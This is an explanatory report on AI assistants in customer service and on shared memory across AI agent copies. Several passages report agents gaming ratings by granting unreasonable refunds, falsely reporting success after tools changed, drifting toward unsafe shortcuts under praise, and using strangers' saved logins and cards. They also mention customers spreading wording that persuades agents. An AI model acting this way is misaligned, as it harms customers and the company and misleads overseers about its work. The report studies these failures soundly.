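### More evidence on experience, and its limits

A third experiment, by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, also found that newcomers gained most. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises their study of 138 representatives and more than 250,000 chats. Representatives with an assistant replied 22% faster on average, and completely new representatives replied an estimated 70% faster. Having the assistant was equivalent to nearly five months of experience.

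The AI assistant helped little with repeat complaints. Many of these came from recurring delivery failures, which a better message could not fix. Speed could even do harm when a chatbot had just failed, because customers who then got a very quick reply from the representative suspected they were still talking to a machine.

*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, by Zhang and Narayandas, reports that at the same company, an American meal-delivery firm, representatives who worked only in chat were happier with the assistant. Those who also answered phone calls or emails were less happy when they had to work without it. The assistant also made representatives less likely to report feeling very happy, perhaps because they no longer felt that they were solving the customer's problem themselves.

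The model in that experiment was trained on more than three million conversations. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that the developer did not update it during the study and that its benefits stayed roughly constant. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, people who got the assistant later received a more recently updated version, yet their first-month gains were about the same as those of earlier users. Pooling knowledge raised performance quickly in both companies, but neither study found the steady improvement that the systems-engineering argument predicts. Both studies used technology from 2020 and 2021, so they are weak evidence about what newer systems can learn.

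Experiments outside customer service give more mixed evidence on whether AI narrows skill gaps. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,174 adults worked on a business problem with or without AI. More educated people outperformed less educated people by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. Skill differences still affected performance on a later task without AI, so people who do better work with AI have not necessarily caught up in skill.

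AI can also create a new gap between people who use it well and people who don't. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked people to teach themselves a technical subject. Those who were good at questioning the AI and checking its answers gained most, while others gained little or did worse. The customer-service assistants offered suggestions without being asked, so these skills may have mattered less.

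### More productive, easier to replace, or both

An assistant that helps a newcomer do the work of someone with six months' experience makes the newcomer more productive, but it also makes experienced colleagues easier to replace with other people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000 in the United States. Supervisors also spend much of their time coaching new staff. If newcomers learn faster, an employer loses less when someone leaves and has less reason to pay extra for experience.

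It is not known whether employers acted on this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, total demand for labour or the skills of new recruits. Managers told them that faster work may have raised bonuses, an estimated 20% to 40% of pay, but that companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. Newer representatives with the assistant were less likely to quit, although the company may have favoured people it expected to stay when deciding who got it.

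The number of jobs depends on how many more contacts a company handles when each one takes less work. If 1,000 representatives become 15% more productive and contacts stay the same, the company needs only 1,000 / 1.15 ≈ 870 of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues roughly estimate a 12% saving in hours. If contacts rise by 15%, all 1,000 jobs remain, and if they rise by 25%, the company needs about 1,087 people. Such growth is possible because some customers now put up with a problem rather than wait in a queue. At Alibaba, access to an AI assistant made chats only 1.1% shorter, so it would add or remove far fewer jobs there.

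Whether software can replace representatives depends on how much they add by rejecting or correcting its suggestions. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, representatives followed only 38% of suggestions. Removing the representatives would have harmed customers if most of the other suggestions were wrong or irrelevant, but they were adding little if those suggestions were as good as what they wrote instead. Representatives who followed the most suggestions gained about 25% in productivity, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

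An experiment would answer this if it compared representatives working alone, representatives with an assistant, and an AI agent working alone on the same contacts. None of these three field experiments included an AI agent working alone. Their assistants also date from 2020 to early 2024, and representatives would probably have less reason to reject a current model's suggestions.

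## How lessons from one conversation can reach all the others

The assistants in these experiments passed on new lessons only when a developer retrained the model. The systems-engineering argument depends on much faster sharing, where whatever one copy of an AI agent learns from a customer soon improves the work of every other copy.

### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* makes the boldest version of this claim. Patel thinks most people picture advanced AI as a very smart assistant and overlook what many copies could do together. He imagines a Google run by a central AI called mega-Sundar, after the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Mega-Sundar would send out specialised copies of itself to do the company's work, then absorb what they learned from every engineering decision and customer conversation.

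People can't copy knowledge from one brain to another, so they spend years teaching one another. AI copies could share even tacit knowledge, the know-how nobody has written down, without losing any of it. A firm with millions of copies would also make more discoveries, since each copy adds chances for a useful experiment or a lucky mistake.

Patel was only 25% sure that this picture was roughly right. He was also describing future AI that can do almost anything a person can, not the models companies use today.

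He was more cautious in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He wrote that AI agents might do jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model, but that the benefit would probably shrink as the number of copies grew. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He also thought that continual learning as good as a person's could take another five to ten years.

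Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, describes a model that changes every day as it learns from millions of working sessions. He expects this to favour the leading AI company, because the best model attracts the most work and so has the most to learn from. Eight months earlier, he had put more weight on rivals quickly copying any breakthrough. He concedes that merging many separately updated copies into one model may be harder than updating a single copy, but he expects engineers to solve that too.

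### The arithmetic of rare problems

Customer service suits this argument well because it involves so many contacts. A representative who takes 40 contacts a day, 230 days a year, handles 9,200 a year. If a problem comes up once in every 50,000 contacts, she will see it about once every 5.4 years, and she may well have left the job by then. An AI system that handles 10 million contacts a year will see the same problem about 200 times a year. If it learns the solution from the first ten cases, the other 190 customers benefit.

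A contact centre with 1,087 representatives that handles 10 million contacts a year also meets the problem 200 times. If those cases fall at random among the representatives, about 183 of them will see the problem at least once and only about 16 will see it more than once, so hardly anyone will gain much experience of it.

People also pool such experience by asking a colleague, passing the case to a more experienced supervisor, or getting the manual changed. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes how representatives on Alibaba's shopping site worked from decision trees that set out replies and actions for common situations. A newcomer with a good manual can solve a problem she has never seen. A shared memory should therefore be compared with a well-run contact centre, not with one person working alone. Its advantage is probably greatest for problems too rare for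 anyone to have written up, and close to zero for routine ones such as password resets.

The figure of 200 also overstates how much there is to learn. There is usually less to learn from the hundredth case of a problem than from the second, as Patel says of his consultants. Ten times as many contacts would include problems that are ten times as rare, but each of those affects a tenth as large a share of customers.

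Few companies have 10 million contacts a year. One with 100,000 would see the problem about twice a year. It could see more cases by pooling its lessons with other companies, but an airline's refund rules are of little use to a bank, and competitors have reasons not to share what they know. Each of the live systems described below either learns within a single company or keeps every client's lessons separate.

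### From a contact to a lesson

Software has to complete five steps to turn one customer's experience into better service for another. Suppose an airline owes a passenger a $100 refund to a gift card that has since expired. The AI agent sends the money to the card and the booking system reports success, but the passenger can't spend it. She comes back a week later, and a representative gives her a voucher instead.

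1. **Record.** The software stores both conversations, the commands that the AI agent sent, the system's responses and what the representative did.
2. **Judge the outcome.** It marks the first contact as a failure because the passenger came back. Without that second contact, it would probably have recorded a success.
3. **Extract a lesson.** A language model leaves out the passenger's name and booking and writes a general rule: check whether a gift card has expired before refunding it, and offer a voucher if it has.
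4. **Merge.** The store already contains a rule that money goes back to whatever the customer paid with. The new lesson has to become an exception to it, or the AI agent will later find two rules that conflict.
5. **Retrieve.** Months later, another passenger writes "my refund has vanished". The search has to find the lesson although the message mentions neither a gift card nor an expiry date.

Working systems follow much of this sequence. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes Vigil, which answers questions in on-call technical support. When it can't answer and a human analyst steps in, Vigil looks for a definite answer in the conversation and stores it with the question. It later refines these pairs and deletes references that could lead to wrong answers.

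Much of the potential benefit can be lost before a lesson reaches other conversations. Moshe Hazoom, Gal Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Iterate Until Retrieved*, measured some of these losses in two live systems that answer technical questions and help support engineers at several companies. Users often report that an answer was wrong, but a remark such as "not helpful" contains nothing anyone else can use. In a sample of 5,000 pieces of feedback, 42% of those on the question-answering system and 22% of those on the support-ticket system contained a reusable fact.

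Saving a fact also doesn't ensure that the software will find it again. In one example, the software told a user that anyone with access to the administration panel could reset a colleague's password. The user replied that only a "Workspace Owner" could do so, and the software saved the correction. But when it searched for an answer to "user reset isn't working for my team lead", a general article about resetting your own password ranked above the correction.

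At the median company, the search had to find each new correction among about 450,000 documents. For 110 real questions related to saved corrections, it found the right correction 52% of the time, and the answer cited it 41% of the time. For support tickets, which are longer and often cover several issues, the search found the right one only 35% of the time.

Hazoom and colleagues improved this by having the software test each correction right after writing it. The software asks the live system several likely questions, checks which ones fail to bring up the correction, and rewrites the entry up to three times. In the password example, it added the words "another user's" and a description of what the user would see on the screen. Retrieval rose to 77% for the real questions and 78% for the tickets. The process cost about $0.31 and took about two minutes per correction.

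The researchers then hid the corrections from a random 20% of users for five days. Those users became about 11% less likely to give an answer a thumbs-up, compared with the trend among the others, though the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Sharing lessons this way seems to help, but it falls well short of the perfect transfer Patel imagines, since even after the rewriting, the system didn't bring up the lesson for about one relevant question in five.

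### Three places to keep a lesson

A company can keep lessons in a separate store of short entries, in its official knowledge base and the AI agent's standing instructions, or in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds.

| | Separate store | Knowledge base and instructions | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a lesson | Software writes an entry | People or software revise a document or instruction | Developers retrain the model on examples |
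| Typical delay | Minutes, plus any approval | Hours to weeks | Weeks |
| Removing a lesson | Delete the entry | Restore the earlier version | Retrain, or restore the earlier model |
| Main weakness | The search may miss the entry | Somebody has to document the rule | Training needs many examples |

LinkedIn chose the option in the middle column because its products and policies change too quickly for repeated retraining, according to Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*. Its software improves the AI agent's instructions by a kind of artificial evolution. A language model writes a set of alternative instructions, and the software scores each one on test conversations, keeps the best, then combines and alters those to produce the next set. The software discards any version that breaks a company rule. The process usually runs once a week,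 and LinkedIn can go back to an earlier version if results get worse.

LinkedIn compared this system with its previous one by randomly dividing users between them for two weeks. The share of product and technical questions that never reached a representative rose from 33.7% to 42.7%; for cancellations, it rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. These figures include conversations whether or not the customer's problem was solved. When customers did need a person, the new system sent them to the right queue 68.8% of the time, up from 38.2%. It also searched for documents differently, so learning may account for only part of these gains.

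Wang and colleagues point out that better instructions can't make up for a missing document. If nobody has written down the rule for expired gift cards, the best the AI agent can do is avoid inventing one. To fill such gaps, the software described in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) asks a human operator for the missing knowledge, and the operator decides what to teach it.

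Weights can hold habits that are hard to put into words, such as knowing which question to ask next. The assistant in *Generative AI at Work* passed on the habits of the best representatives this way. But a developer can't look up a single lesson in the weights and delete it, and training on new lessons can weaken old ones.

### Facts to keep apart and lessons to share

Customer memory works differently, even when several AI agents use it. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026), "shared" means that different agents serving the same person can share information about that person. One agent records lasting preferences, another records the current task and a third answers questions. Central software controls which facts the third agent sees and keeps everything private unless an agent has marked it for sharing.

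In trials with invented users, GPT-4o scored 4.69 out of 5 for using a person's profile under this arrangement, compared with 1.05 with an ordinary memory service that kept each agent's notes separate. The gain is large but limited to serving that one person.

A system that learns from many customers has to separate what is useful to everyone from what is true of only one person. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system built to do this and released in September 2026. It assumes that each user has a personal AI agent. If one person's agent finds a good way to book a table, for example, the method may help everyone, but the choice of a quiet corner may not.

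ShareMem processes each experience in two stages. First, a language model compares it with up to five related lessons from the same user and decides whether to add, replace or remove a lesson, or change nothing. The model is supposed to strip out personal details, writing, for example, "check the user's seating preference" instead of "ask for a corner table". The second stage begins only if the first changes the user's collection. The model then makes a separate decision about the collection that all users share.

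When a new task arrives, ShareMem ranks the user's own lessons and the shared ones together and gives the AI agent the best five. Lessons from the same website or type of service take priority, and broader ones fill any remaining places. ShareMem handles preferences separately. The AI agent starts with up to ten of the user's preferences and can search for more while it works, but the software never lets it search anyone else's.

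Hu and colleagues tested ShareMem with four models. In the web tasks, the AI agent had to choose the right action on recorded pages of real websites. The service tasks involved deliveries, shops and travel, with 56 simulated users whose preferences changed over time. The table shows the share of correct steps on the web tasks and the share of service tasks completed, averaged over three attempts.

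| Model | Web, own memory | Web, ShareMem | Services, own memory | Services, everything shared | Services, ShareMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.1% | 47.2% | 26.9% | 25.9% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.2% | 48.0% | 22.6% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.7% | 43.1% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.3% | 47.6% | 21.9% | 23.0% | 23.1% |

ShareMem scored 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points higher than separate memories for each user on the web tasks, and about 1.8 points higher on average on the service tasks. Sharing everything, including other users' preferences, did worse than ShareMem with every model. It still slightly beat separate memories on average on the service tasks, but in a third test, on programming, it averaged 64 points out of 100, compared with 67 for separate memories and 69 for ShareMem. Some AI agents applied other users' preferences even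 though the software had labelled them as someone else's.

The gains are consistent but small, and success on the service tasks stayed below 30%. None of these models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so stronger models might do much better. Customer memory mattered far more than shared lessons on these tasks. Qwen completed 7% of them with no memory, 27% when it remembered users' preferences, and 29% with everything ShareMem added. Even then, it succeeded in all three attempts on only 11% of the tasks.

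In further experiments with Qwen, sharing helped less when users had more relevant experience of their own. ShareMem's advantage was 4.1 points in the main web test, where a user's own history never included the website in question. The advantage fell to 1.3 points when users already had experience of the right website for about half of their tasks, and disappeared when they had it for nearly all of them. Similarly, in the field experiments with AI assistants, newcomers gained most from other people's experience. This suggests that a shared memory within a single company would bring large gains at first and smaller ones once it covered the common problems.

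Bad examples also did more damage when users shared them. Hu and colleagues replaced correct demonstrations of the web tasks with the AI agents' own attempts, which were often wrong. ShareMem's score fell by 5.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for separate memories, partly because the shared lessons usually came from the right website and so had more influence.

Keeping more lessons didn't raise scores, either. On the programming tasks, software that only added lessons accumulated more than 460 in each of three test groups, but scored about four points lower than ShareMem, which kept 40, 17 and 1. The group with a single shared lesson had the highest score, although each user also had their own collection.

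These tests covered personal assistants, and none involved a company's refund policy or an angry customer. The evidence on those comes from live systems that learn from customer service representatives.

### Learning from representatives' corrections

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb in which 40 representatives taught an AI assistant while serving customers. The assistant offered two replies to each message. The representative said which was better, whether she had used it and why, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what knowledge was missing. The company collected this feedback on more than 5,000 cases and used it to retrain both the document search and the model that wrote replies. Retraining took weeks, down from three months when people labelled past conversations in spreadsheets.

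The retrained search found 71% of the relevant documents, up from 63%, and representatives adopted suggestions 4.5% more often. But retraining on the old kind of labels also raised the share of documents found, to 67%, so about half of that improvement didn't depend on learning during live work. The developers had to keep old examples in the training data because a model trained on the new feedback alone did worse than one trained on both, even on recent cases.

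Teaching the assistant took each representative about an hour a day, based on feedback on about 11 cases with four steps of one to two minutes each. Zhao and colleagues report that these representatives remained about as productive as their peers. Reviewers agreed with 77% of the reports of missing knowledge that representatives made during a contact, but only 64% of those made afterwards.

The technology company T-Tech went further and let its software take some actions alone. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) describe three stages in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*. First, the software records what representatives type and click, and a model learns to predict their next action. Next, the software suggests actions, which representatives accept or correct, and a second model learns from those decisions to estimate whether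 a suggestion is right. Finally, the software carries out the actions that the second model rates highly enough and leaves the rest to a person.

In a week-long test with about 15,500 customers in each group, the software cut the time representatives spent per customer by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds, with no significant change in quality. It completed 45% of sessions by itself. It could take on a new type of request in about two weeks, without anyone writing rules for that type.

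A correction didn't always mean that the software had made a mistake. Borovkov and colleagues examined 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37% were rejected because of personal preference or because the step was optional. From these rejections, the software could learn that it had been wrong when it hadn't. Adding 40,000 corrections to the training data improved the model's accuracy on the kind of suggestion that representatives had been rejecting, but only from 15% to 26%.

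T-Tech also keeps its software under supervision for types of request that have too few examples. Even a large system may see an unusual problem only 200 times a year, which may be too few examples to train a model, even if they are plenty for a person writing a page in the manual.

A second T-Tech system learns from what representatives tell customers. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* that copying representatives' replies is risky even when the replies are correct. A representative may see a record that the AI agent can't open, so a model that imitates her learns to state facts it can't check. An AI checker compared 8,680 statements from past replies with the company's documents and customer records, and could fully confirm only 75% of them. The company used the confirmed statements as training material and the rest to find gaps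 in its documents and software.

During training, the model received a higher score for replies that were both well supported and complete. Leaving out some smaller adjustments, the formula was

score = p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

Here p is the share of the reply's factual statements supported by what the AI agent looked up, and c is the share of the representative's confirmed statements that the reply covers. A fully supported reply that covers half of the confirmed statements scores 1 × 0.65 = 0.65. A reply that covers all of them but has only half of its own factual statements supported scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. When the researchers rewarded coverage alone, 77% of the model's written answers contained unsupported claims or broke a rule, compared with 9% under the final scoring system.

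T-Tech then tested this AI agent on questions about its referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. Over eight days and about 17,500 conversations per group, containment was 80.8% with the AI agent and 63.3% with the company's older scripted bot. The share of customers who came back within 48 hours was 28.9% with the AI agent and 34.1% with the older bot, which suggests that the AI agent was solving more problems, not just ending more conversations. In a separate review, experts found critical errors in 0.7% of the AI agent's contacts.

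This is the best live evidence that software can turn representatives' knowledge into good automated service. However, it covers one narrow subject, and the AI agent could look things up but couldn't change an account or pay a bonus. People also did much of the learning. Editors revised the documents, developers gave the software access to more records, and assessors reviewed 674 answers to work out which mistakes to penalise.

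### Is learning on the job the missing piece?

All of these systems need developers, editors or separate software to turn experience into lessons. A good employee does this without help, and Patel (June 2025) argued that this ability is the main thing language models lack. He thought large companies hadn't transformed their work with AI because it was hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models, not because managers were slow to change.

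Patel doesn't think written notes can substitute for practice. He imagines a beginner who tries to play the saxophone, then writes notes for the next beginner, who reads them, tries to play, and adds her own. No matter how many students do this, none will play well at the first attempt, because the skill has to build up in one person's brain. If calming a furious customer is a skill of this kind, no file of lessons will be enough, and an AI agent will need weights that change with practice.

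In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that AI has options the students lack. A model can read hundreds of thousands of words before it starts, search through far more, write its own tools and split a job among several copies. Its developers can also return it to the same state and try different written notes as often as they like. Mowshowitz says that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone essentially perfectly. He accepts that nobody has solved continual learning, but thinks AI could transform the economy without it.

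He adds that training a person can take years. Patel had probably spent more than a hundred hours on his own AI tools, but Mowshowitz considers that tiny compared with what could be done. A company that invested as much in a specialised model as in its staff might get a much better model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, believes that some fine-tuning, or extra training on examples of a particular kind of work, would probably have solved the podcast-editing tasks that frustrated Patel. Greenblatt sees the difference between this and human learning as one of degree. People are better at judging whether they have done something well, and they learn more from each attempt, but AI is improving at both.

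On this view, a developer could train a general model for customer service, a telecom company could train it further on its own contacts, and the billing department could train it again. The model wouldn't learn by itself, but it might not need to. Patel objects that jobs are full of small tasks that differ from one workplace to the next, and that building a training process for each would cost more than it's worth. That is a serious problem for a laboratory with its own way of preparing slides, or for a podcast with one editor, but much less so for a contact centre that handles the same kind of request thousands of times a month.

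Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI will learn a job's details and preferences as well as a person does, and Mowshowitz would bet on an earlier date. AI executives also disagree about how soon continual learning will arrive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has sided with Patel, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has been more optimistic, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Results from T-Tech's two systems give both sides some support. In the system that clicks through the company's software, a small model trained on representatives' work chose the right type of action 79% of the time, compared with 48% for the best general model, which had only written instructions. But on the referral programme, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 reached 85.2% containment in a trial without such training, slightly above the 84.4% of T-Tech's trained model. Training did make answers more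 trustworthy. In an earlier test, GPT-5.5 made unsupported claims or broke a rule about twice as often as the trained model.

A likely reason for the difference is that the rules of the referral programme fitted into twelve files that GPT-5.5 could search, while nobody had written down all the steps that representatives take in the company's software. A shared text memory may be enough if a company can document its work this fully. When the knowledge exists only in what representatives do, the software has to learn from thousands of examples of their work, and a company that has already dismissed them can't collect new examples.

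## What shared memory does not fix

Passing a lesson to every copy of an AI agent improves service only if the lesson holds for later customers and missing knowledge caused the original failure. Both conditions are assumptions in the systems-engineering argument that shared lessons lead to human-level quality. Most tests of shared memory use simulated users and cases that researchers built to expose a weakness, so they are better evidence of how shared memory fails than of how often it does.

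### One customer's rule, another customer's error

Suppose a representative waives a $75 change fee for a passenger travelling to a funeral. If the software stores this as "waive the change fee when a passenger asks", every later passenger who asks will get the exception. A human representative can draw the same wrong conclusion, but it will affect only the passengers she serves.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily AI agents make this kind of mistake when nobody is trying to mislead them. In one example, a user asks a hospital database how many patients there were "last year" and explains that she means the past 12 months. The AI agent stores her definition. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets 2 instead of the correct answer, 0.

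The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. Twenty-five concerned two databases of hospital records, and nine concerned a simulated workspace on the messaging service Slack. They paired each convention with up to three tasks from other users that the AI agent could complete correctly without the shared memory, so any new error came from what the earlier user had left behind. They ran each pair three times. The AI agent went wrong in 60% and 71% of runs on the two databases and in 57% in the workspace.

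Those rates don't predict how often this would happen at an airline. Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would cause errors if reused, and their AI agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. But the errors were hard to notice. On one database, 98% of failures were confident wrong answers, which a user would have had no obvious reason to question.

The researchers also tried having a language model rewrite everything before it entered the shared memory, keeping the facts and the task but removing personal preferences, private definitions and working habits. If the model couldn't separate the two, it saved nothing. In the Slack workspace, this cut the error rate from 57% to 6%. On the databases, the rate fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the memory there also contained program code. For example, removing a sentence about rounding costs to the nearest dollar leaves the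 command that rounds them in place. An AI agent that stores past refund commands as examples could have the same problem.

Private data can also reach the wrong customer. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 logins from 99 simulated users into one memory. The search returned someone else's login for 85% of the apps a task required, but AI agents rarely used one. Misuse became common only when the memory lacked the user's own login and presented a single login belonging to someone else as the user's. Seven models then used that login in 80% to 94% of runs. One agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed all nine of the test's checks because the user received the earbuds.

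Adding the owner's name beside each login, with the notes otherwise identical, cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Naming the wrong owner brought much of the misuse back, so the name has to come from a verified session. Keeping other people's records out of the search results altogether is safer still. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which any one of three measures stopped the leak: a separate store for each user, a filter on the owner's name, or an ownership check on the search results.

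Such rules protect people only if the software enforces them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that was supposed to stop less trusted AI agents from reading other groups' records, but it checked only that both groups belonged to the same client, so the agents could read them anyway. After the developers fixed the program, all 36 repeat attempts failed. The systems-engineering argument relies on repairs like this one. Controlling who can add lessons and recording where each one came from also help against people who deliberately plant false ones.

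### Lessons that go out of date

When a policy changes, a shared memory may contain hundreds of lessons that depend on the old version. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this problem on 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. A search that ranked statements by similarity to the question put an outdated version first for 53% of questions, because the old and new versions matched about equally well.

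Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. However, the models still received the old version as well, and one of the two tested answered less accurately than it had without the sorting. Overwriting the old version avoids this, but the software must recognise that two statements are about the same thing. When every statement used a person's full name, exact name matching put the current fact first 97% of the time. This fell to 17% when later statements used shortened names. Better matching methods that also worked when saving facts raised it to between 71% and 78%.

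A company has an easier task because it writes its own rules and can number them. If each lesson records the rule it depends on, the software can withdraw the lesson when the rule changes. *Learning on the Job* describes a simpler safeguard, in which the AI agent's instructions let it use the shared memory alongside the official documents but give the documents priority.

Customers can reintroduce an old rule themselves. A passenger might write, "Since I have 90 days to claim, what form do I need?" after the airline has cut the limit to 30. In *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test with 400 scenarios about outdated memories, models often accepted false assumptions like this in users' questions.

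Experience can also make an AI agent perform worse than a beginner. In *Experience Rot* (2026), Xu, Yin and colleagues changed agents' tools without warning. Agents new to the task mostly succeeded, while experienced ones failed on most tasks. The experienced agents copied commands that had worked before, even when the tool's description showed the change, and then reported success. The failure grew with experience, and announcing the change barely helped. Wiping the memory creates another problem, because agents needed experience to succeed when a tool's documentation was incomplete.

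Having an AI rewrite the rules can do more harm than leaving them alone. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), two OpenAI models each rewrote the airline and retail policies from tau2-bench thirty times, without learning whether the new versions worked. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 64.0% of the 164 tasks with the original policies, but only 25.6% with its own final versions. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 72.6% to 18.9%.

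The policies had drifted towards what the models would have written without seeing the originals, and they lost the company's less predictable rules most often. Restoring those rules raised success to 48.2% and 37.8%, while restoring the other lost passages didn't help. LinkedIn's weekly process is less exposed to this drift because it tests every new version and can return to an old one.

These weaknesses may be partly due to a lack of research. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works on AI agents with lasting memory and related subjects, and found that researchers had focused more on storing and finding information than on correcting or deleting it. Better tools for managing changes to stored information would probably remove many of these errors.

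### When a closed chat counts as a success

Correcting a lesson requires knowing that it was wrong, and the evidence in customer service is often misleading. A customer who stops writing may have gotten what she wanted, or she may have given up.

Suppose an AI agent can respond to a disputed charge in two ways. It can look into the charge, which takes several questions, or it can send a link to a help page and end the chat. The results for 1,000 customers might be:

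| | Looks into the charge | Sends a link |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent solves the problem | 600 | 350 |
| Customer gives up | 100 | 550 |
| Customer reaches a representative | 300 | 100 |
| Representative solves the problem | 270 | 90 |
| Containment | 70% | 90% |
| Problems solved in total | 870 | 440 |

A system that learns from containment will send the link more and more often. If it starts by using each method half the time, containment is 80% and 655 customers get their problem solved. Once it always sends the link, containment rises to 90%, but only 440 customers get their problem solved. Managers who look only at containment will see steady progress, and a shared memory will spread the mistake to every copy.

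Counting customers who come back helps only if enough of them do. Let r be the share of customers who return within a week after giving up, and suppose nobody else returns. The company will then count 700 − 100r apparent successes for looking into the charge and 900 − 550r for sending a link. Looking into the charge, the better method, comes out ahead only if r is above 200/450, or about 44%. If the disputed sum is small, or customers have moved to a competitor, too few may return, and the software will still learn to send a link.

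Customer ratings can mislead in a different way. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an AI agent that remembered its past actions and their ratings. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its results on the researchers' test cases collapsed at round 60. This was one simulated run with an older model, but it shows that a single high rating for a bad decision can change an agent's behaviour even after dozens of sound decisions.

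The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and ratings. In more than 60% of them, leading models of 2025 did whatever had earned good ratings before, at the expense of the customer or the company. Without the record, none of the models did this. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves lowered the average rate of this behavior from 71.8% to 51.4%.

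Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *MemEvoBench* that bad feedback can make models' responses increasingly unsafe. Nine models started with a mixture of sound and misleading memories, including some about customer service. When simulated users praised shortcuts and criticised caution, the share of unsafe responses rose from 72% in the first round to 88% in the third. Without that feedback, it rose from 76% to 80%. Because the starting memories were designed to mislead, the difference between the two increases matters more than the high rates themselves.

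With biased feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 80% of questions in the third round, but to 30% when it could search the web and correct its memories. A company can also give its software better evidence by following up with a random sample of customers who stopped contacting it and checking whether promised refunds reached their accounts. T-Tech tracked return visits as well as containment when it tested its AI agent. But these checks cost money, and a firm under pressure to cut costs may rely on the containment figure alone.

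### Old systems and missing authority

An AI agent may know exactly what to do and be unable to do it. In the earlier example of the expired gift card, the shared memory might contain the right lesson, which is to offer a voucher. But the agent can't offer one if the vouchers are in a separate system it can't access.

Ryan Wang, chief executive of Assembled, which sells AI agents for customer service, thinks outsiders underestimate this problem. He told Allison, in *What Call Centers Teach Us About AI and the Future of Learning*, that representatives work across several unreliable systems at once, and that each company has its own mix of old tools, some custom-built. Many of his customers were still moving to the cloud. A few weeks after Altman's remarks in 2025, he said he expected that companies could automate about half of today's tasks within three to five years, but doubted that they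 would ever automate everything.

Wang's doubts deserve some weight because he would profit from more automation. But connecting systems is ordinary engineering, and T-Tech's software partly avoids the need for it by clicking through the same screens as representatives. Old systems therefore seem more likely to delay automation than to prevent it. Wang also says that customers keep asking new questions because products keep changing, a problem that better connections won't solve.

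Engineering can't solve the problem of authority, because a company has to decide for itself how generous to be. When a passenger misses the refund deadline by a day because she was in hospital, somebody has to decide whether to make an exception. Many human representatives can't make that decision either, which may be why AI assistance didn't reduce repeat contacts at Alibaba.

A company could let its AI agent grant exceptions worth up to $50 and send larger ones to a supervisor, but it might still hesitate to give the agent as much freedom as an experienced employee. Copies of the same agent tend to share weaknesses, unlike a thousand human representatives, so a customer who finds wording that persuades the agent can post it online for others to use. Spending limits and random checks reduce that risk, but the company still has to decide how much of it to accept.

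### Legal responsibility and the reuse of data

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the airline's website correctly stated that passengers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

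The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the other page. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is easy to apply to newer AI agents.

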